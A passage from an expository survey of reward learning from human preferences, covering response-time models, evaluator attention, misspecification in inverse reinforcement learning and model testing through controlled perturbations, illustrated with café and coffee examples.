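Shirali and colleagues use pairs of votes from the same person to estimate how widely people's preferences vary, and then correct the fitted reward for this variation, though only approximately. If the developer has a vote from every group on every question, they can recover the average reward exactly, for example by fitting a reward to each group and averaging the results.

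They also tested a method that uses only votes on which all the groups agree. Three simulated groups with different tastes in length cast the votes, and a language model learned the reward. The learned reward's rankings agreed with the average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for a reward fitted to anonymous votes.

### What response times reveal

The time an evaluator takes can show how strong her preference is. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up noisily at an average speed d, the difference in reward, until it reaches a threshold a in favour of one option. The log-odds of the choice are 2·a·d, and the average decision time is a·tanh(a·d)/d. If we count a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1, then

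average choice / average time = d/a.

If we know the threshold a, the ratio gives the difference in reward, d. If we don't know a, we can combine the ratio with the log-odds to find both, as long as the evidence is equally noisy for everyone.

Response times help most when one option nearly always wins. If someone picks the better option 99.8% of the time and a = 1, the formulas in Sawarni and colleagues' paper imply that an estimate from choices alone needs about 40 times as many answers as one that also uses response times.

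However, the model suggests a limit. Suppose a difference is so hard to see that evidence builds up at a tenth of the usual speed.

| Reason for the near-even vote | Difference in reward | Speed of evidence | Threshold | Votes for the better answer | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answers are close | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| The evaluator is hasty | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.01 |
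| The difference is hard to see | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |

Response times would expose the hasty evaluator, but they would not distinguish close answers from a hidden difference.

Xing is more optimistic, based on an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Responses took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. Response times therefore carried some information about the size of the difference, while individual choices carried almost none. But the experimenters varied only the size of the difference, not how well they hid it, so the results don't show that response times can reveal a large difference that people fail to notice.

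The same experiment recorded where people looked. For a given gap, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step improvement in its angle. Gaze might therefore help an observer estimate η. But people may also look longer at an option because they are already about to choose it.

Response times also differ between people for reasons unrelated to preference. Kaufmann and colleagues' method therefore only ranks each person's answers from fastest to slowest, and treats the faster ones as stronger preferences. In simulations, it performed as well as the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data. The response times were simulated, so real ones might help less.

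Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, needs response times to adapt to a new person from a few examples. Their proof covers a simplified network that averages the person's votes and applies one fixed linear rule to them. This rule is why the network fails without response times, since in their model an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit could recover the person's reward from enough votes on sufficiently varied pairs.

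### More attention or better questions

A more direct remedy is to help evaluators see the difference. Suppose giving them twice as long doubles β. When β is low, each vote then carries about four times as much information, so the same working hours yield half as many votes but about twice as much information in total. Xing proposes experiments on how time, access to information and help from AI affect what can be learned from votes.

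Help can also distort the result. An assistant that points out the dangerous dose raises β, because the evaluator can judge the difference for herself. If the assistant just recommends an answer, it may change η instead, and the votes will partly reflect its opinion. For evaluators who see only a log, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements that take little effort with a few that take more and are based on everything that happened, or letting evaluators question the AI system, which requires a way to get truthful answers from it.

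Choosing questions well can reduce the number of votes needed, but it can't make up for evaluators' lack of attention. Xing proves this for any method, including one that picks each question after seeing all the earlier answers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely reward functions, and no two answers differ in reward by more than 1 under any of them. By Xing's bound, finding the true one with at least 90% probability takes at least 12 votes if β = 1, and at least about 1,100 if β = 0.1 for every question.

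Choosing questions by the usual rule can make things worse. A developer who assumes that β = 1 everywhere will look for near-even votes, because they seem most informative. She may then keep asking about the two medical answers, where the vote is near-even only because evaluators overlook the dose. She would do better to show them the two doses side by side and ask which is safe. That would draw their attention to the dose, although their reply still wouldn't show how much they value safety compared with the other qualities of a good answer.

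## What goes wrong when the assumed model of the person is false

To infer rewards from choices, an observer needs a model of how the person chooses, and every such model is partly false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. The observer therefore needs to know how wrong her model can be before the reward she infers misleads her.

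### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who has unlimited data but assumes the wrong rule linking a person's rewards to their behaviour. She picks any reward that would produce the observed behaviour under her rule. Her model is robust to the error if every reward she could pick is close enough to the true one.

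They use two standards to judge how close the inferred reward is to the true one. The weaker standard requires both rewards to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect optimiser | None | None |
| Softmax choice, valuing actions as if later choices will be perfect | Any rule that makes the best actions the most likely and gives every action some chance | Only a wrong β |
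| Softmax choice, expecting later choices to be noisy too | A wrong β, and others with no simple description | Only a wrong β |

The perfect-optimiser model performs worst because it doesn't allow for mistakes. If the man choosing between the two cafés picks B 62% of the time, an observer who assumes he always chooses optimally has to conclude that he likes both equally.

A false assumption about how a person chooses does less damage when the assumed model is softmax. Suppose three restaurants are worth 10, 9 and 0 to a woman, and she goes to the best one 90% of the time and to each of the others 5%. An observer who assumes softmax choice will correctly identify her favourite but wrongly conclude that she values the other two equally.

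A wrong β is the only error that preserves the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by potential shaping, by redistributing an action's reward among its possible outcomes, or by positive rescaling. The first two changes don't affect a softmax policy, and rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing β.

### Why a slightly wrong discount factor can do great damage

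Skalse and Abate also prove that, under almost any sensible model of the person, a wrong discount factor γ or wrong dynamics can lead to the wrong policy being chosen as best. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that no error in γ is small enough to be safe, although they had at first expected a slightly wrong γ to do little harm.

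The reason is potential shaping. Suppose the true discount factor is γ and the observer assumes γ′. If one reward fits the behaviour under her model, so does the same reward plus γ′·E[φ(next state)] − φ(current state), for any φ. We can split this addition into two parts:

(γ·E[φ(next state)] − φ(current state)) + (γ′ − γ)·E[φ(next state)].

The first part is potential shaping for the true γ, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The second part is a bonus for moving towards states where φ is high. However close γ′ is to γ, we can choose φ large enough that this bonus outweighs everything the person cares about.

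In the café example, the true γ is 0.5. If the observer assumes 0.6, the following rewards fit the man's choices perfectly.

| Decision | True reward | A reward that fits if γ is 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.97 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | −4.07 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1.93 |
| Switch from B to A | 1 | 5.03 |

An assistant who plans with these rewards and the true γ will send him to A every day. A reward can mislead the assistant like this only if it makes being in B worth over 5 more than being in A under the observer's model. If she assumed a γ of 0.51, the difference would have to be over 50. A smaller error in γ therefore misleads only an observer who picks a more extreme reward, but she may pick one unless she has a reason to exclude such rewards.

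Getting the dynamics wrong causes similar trouble when rewards depend on outcomes. The cheap cinema ticket gives a seat worth either 100 or −98, so raising the chance of a good seat from 50% to 51% raises the average reward from 1 to 2.98.

Skalse and Abate remove shaping and redistribution from two rewards, rescale both to the same length, and measure the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. With any error in γ or the dynamics, a model of this kind can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60° between the rewards.

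They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to almost the largest possible distance. The man chooses B 50.1% of the time if B is worth 0.01 more to him than A, and 49.9% of the time if A is worth 0.01 more, so a tiny error can reverse the inferred preference. But rescaling hides how little is at stake. If an assistant got his preference backwards, he would lose only 0.01 a day.

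A wrong γ also causes smaller errors when an extra assumption or a second environment helps determine the reward. If the observer assumes that only the café matters and uses a γ of 0.6, she infers that a day in B is worth 0.83 more than a day in A, instead of 1. If she watches him in two environments, one where switching always works and one where it works half the time, she infers that staying in B is worth 0.89 more than staying in A and that choosing B lowers his reward by 0.08. In both cases, an assistant would correctly send him to B.

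### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a bad case. Suppose a man can set the sweetness of his coffee anywhere from 0 to 1. He likes it bitter, but is oddly drawn to a tiny range of settings next to 1. The range is so narrow that he hardly ever lands in it, so a model without this quirk describes him almost perfectly. But if an observer using this model sees only one cup, set to 1, she will conclude that he likes his coffee as sweet as possible.

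Hong and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any data set when actions are continuous. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk would have to exactly match the actions that the observer happened to record.

Their main result is that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The model error is the average, over the person's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's true probability to its probability in the model. The constant c describes how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. With unlimited data, the bound follows because the true reward can fit worse than the best-fitting reward by at most the model error, and a reward far from the best-fitting one would fit much worse.

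Suppose a woman values a crime film 1 more than a comedy, and habit adds another 0.1 to her log-odds of choosing it. An observer who ignores habit infers a difference in value of 1.1. The model error is 0.00095. If the observer knows that the difference lies between −2 and 2, then c is 0.105 and the bound limits the error in the inferred difference to about 0.13.

The bound requires a unique best-fitting reward, which rules out the ambiguity that makes a slightly wrong γ dangerous. Skalse and Abate criticise this requirement because most real data don't meet it. The two results are compatible, and together they give another reason to vary the environment. If one environment leaves a direction of the reward undetermined, c is zero in that direction and the bound doesn't apply there, but adding a second environment can make c positive.

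Another condition is that the fit must worsen steadily in every direction. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in which a step is the best move if a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the step is then evidence for two separate ranges of rewards.

They also derive bounds for when the observer assumes the wrong discount factor γ or the wrong dynamics, but these bounds are weak for patient people, whose γ is close to 1. If a person has five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a γ of 0.97, and the observer assumes a γ of 0.98, the bound on the model error is 500.

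### Tests on simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues used simulations to test how errors in the inferred reward grow as the assumed model of the player becomes less accurate. In three small grids, a player could head past lava for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. The observer had to infer the goal's value. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but some players underestimated this risk and others cared too little about the future. The observer's model ignored both biases. In all three grids, small model errors led to small errors in the inferred value.

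They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the actions of players who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

For a test with human data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten players' combined records, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with near-perfect play. The more closely the model matched the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

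This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each test had only one unknown number, and the "human" was an average of ten people. The models also improved by moving straight towards the policy that had produced the data, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias may leave another uncorrected. However, *Human irrationality* provides some evidence that partial corrections help. In its driving simulation, an observer who assumed the wrong kind of shortsightedness in the driver still did much better than one who assumed softmax choice.

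### Options that the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

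In one of their simulations, a person considered only routes that ended at a goal, and so took a long route through lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal. Its plan earned 0.67 less than it would have if the robot had known which routes she had considered, on a scale where the goal was worth 2.

Errors about which options the person had are not always harmful. In Freedman and colleagues' random tests, robots that overlooked some of the person's options tended to be too confident about the reward, and robots that imagined extra options tended to be too uncertain. If the person would have made the same choice from the real set of options and the robot's assumed set, and both kinds of error are equally likely, their effects on performance cancel out on average. The worst losses occurred when each set contained options that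 the other lacked and only the robot's set contained the best one. In the extreme case, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

The robot could test its assumption by putting the two packets side by side. If the shopper now takes the cheaper one, she probably hadn't noticed it before.

### Testing the model with one more environment

Interventions can therefore test a model as well as help to fit it. Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, proposes fitting a model to a person's responses to some changes and then checking its predictions for changes not used in the fitting. The model passes if its behaviour under the new changes is statistically indistinguishable from the person's.

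In the café example, the observer needs two environments to determine the reward. She can then predict what the man will do in a third, where switching never works and he knows it. His decision no longer affects where he spends the next day, so if only the cafés matter to him, he will try to switch half the time. The table shows what she would predict if something had gone wrong earlier.

| What was wrong | Reward she infers for choosing B instead of A | Predicted choices of B in the third environment | Evenings needed to expose the error |
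| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 50.0% | |
| He didn't notice that switching had become unreliable | 0.50 | 62.2% | About 70 |
| He thought switching worked 75% of the time, not 50% | 0.29 | 57.1% | About 200 |
| He was tired in the second environment (β = 0.8) | −0.20 | 45.0% | About 400 |
| He liked B less by then (0.7 instead of 1) | −0.30 | 42.6% | About 180 |
| She assumed γ = 0.6 instead of 0.5 | −0.08 | 47.9% | About 2,300 |

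The last column shows when the gap between the prediction and 50% reaches two standard errors. With any of the five errors, the model fits the first two environments perfectly but predicts the third wrongly. She can't tell from a failed prediction which assumption was false, because tiredness and a change in taste both make her predict too few choices of B.

A successful prediction doesn't prove the model is right either. Two men with different rewards and different β, but the same product of the two, would pass every test of this kind, as would the anti-rational reading of either man. The test environment also has to differ enough from the earlier ones. Cipresso simulated a system whose inputs either varied widely or hardly changed, and fitted a model to each set of records. On an unseen input, the predictions of the model fitted to widely varying inputs missed the true behaviour by 0.35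 on a standard measure of distance, while those of the other model missed by 1.62.

### Why accuracy doesn't identify the parameters

A model can predict well even if its parameters are wrong. In the original café environment, an observer who always guesses B is right 62% of the time, whether the man likes being in B or only likes moving there.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, study people who alter their applications to get a favourable decision from an automated classifier. They model these people with prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more than equal gains and overweight small probabilities. They apply the model to data from earlier experiments on hiring and medical treatment, and report the classifier's accuracy with two sets of parameters.

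| Data and parameters | Weight of losses | Curvature for gains | Curvature for losses | Probability distortion | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring, common values | 2.20 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 79.8% |
| Hiring, fitted values | 2.18 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 79.8% |
| Medical, common values | 2.20 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 78.3% |
| Medical, fitted values | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 78.3% |

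Lv and colleagues' accuracy figures don't support their conclusion that the parameters are identifiable from human data. In their simulations, accuracy varied by only about 0.3% in either direction as the weight given to losses ranged from 1.75 to 2.75 times that given to gains, so accuracy can't be used to determine that weight. They present this stability as a strength, and it is one for a company that only wants a reliable classifier.

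The accuracy figures also measure how often the classifier labelled people correctly, not how well the model predicted what they did. Lv and colleagues have better evidence of predictive fit from the hiring data, where the average distance between people's actual changes and those predicted by prospect theory was 0.148, compared with 0.297 for a model of perfectly rational applicants. Prospect theory therefore seems to describe these people better. To identify its parameters, Lv and colleagues would need to show that the fit to people's actual changes gets clearly worse when any one parameter moves away from its estimate, even if the others adjust to compensate.

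### What an experiment changes in the person

The experiment itself could cause several of the errors in the café table. People may misunderstand new rules, or need time to learn what their actions now do. Before recording any choices, a researcher can explain the rules, let people practise and ask them what they expect to happen.

Tiredness usually comes late in a session, so it can look like an effect of whichever environment comes last. The researcher can reduce this problem by varying the order of the environments. If the man tires in the second environment, the observer infers that he loses 0.2 by choosing B. If another man with the same tastes sees the environments in reverse order and tires just as much, she infers that he gains an extra 0.2 by choosing B. The two errors cancel when she averages the results.

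People may also behave differently because they know someone is watching. Suppose the man wants to seem adventurous and gets a little extra reward for each switch the observer sees. If this reward is the same in every environment, her model will pass every test she runs but fail when he is alone. She could discover this only by comparing his choices with records from when he didn't know anyone was studying him. Deliberate deception is even harder to detect, because the person can adapt to each test.

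Studying more people would let the researcher keep each session short, but Cipresso warns that a model of a group may not describe any individual in it. The group's combined choices can hide lasting disagreement between its members. Studying one person avoids this problem, but the researcher then has to assume that the person changes little from one trial to the next.

### Informative tests and realistic ones

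The most informative test may also be the least realistic. Cipresso recommends changes that make competing models predict very different behaviour, and notes that stress and sudden disruption can reveal reactions that do not appear under milder conditions. But such changes can distress people or provoke extreme responses that are a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. Cipresso therefore suggests looking for the most informative test that is safe, ethical and practical.

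Virtual reality may ease the conflict, because researchers can control a lifelike scene precisely and repeat it exactly. But Cipresso tested the framework only on a simulated system, so its value for studying people is unproven. Even a successful model would be reliable only within the range of conditions in which researchers had tested it.

The observer of the two cafés faces the same choice. She can tell the true reward from its rival much sooner if she makes switching impossible than if she lets it work half the time. But a man whose decisions have no effect may stop thinking about them and give the same answer every evening. Letting switching work half the time makes the experiment longer, but it is closer to what happens when a popular café fills up, so he is more likely to choose as he normally would.
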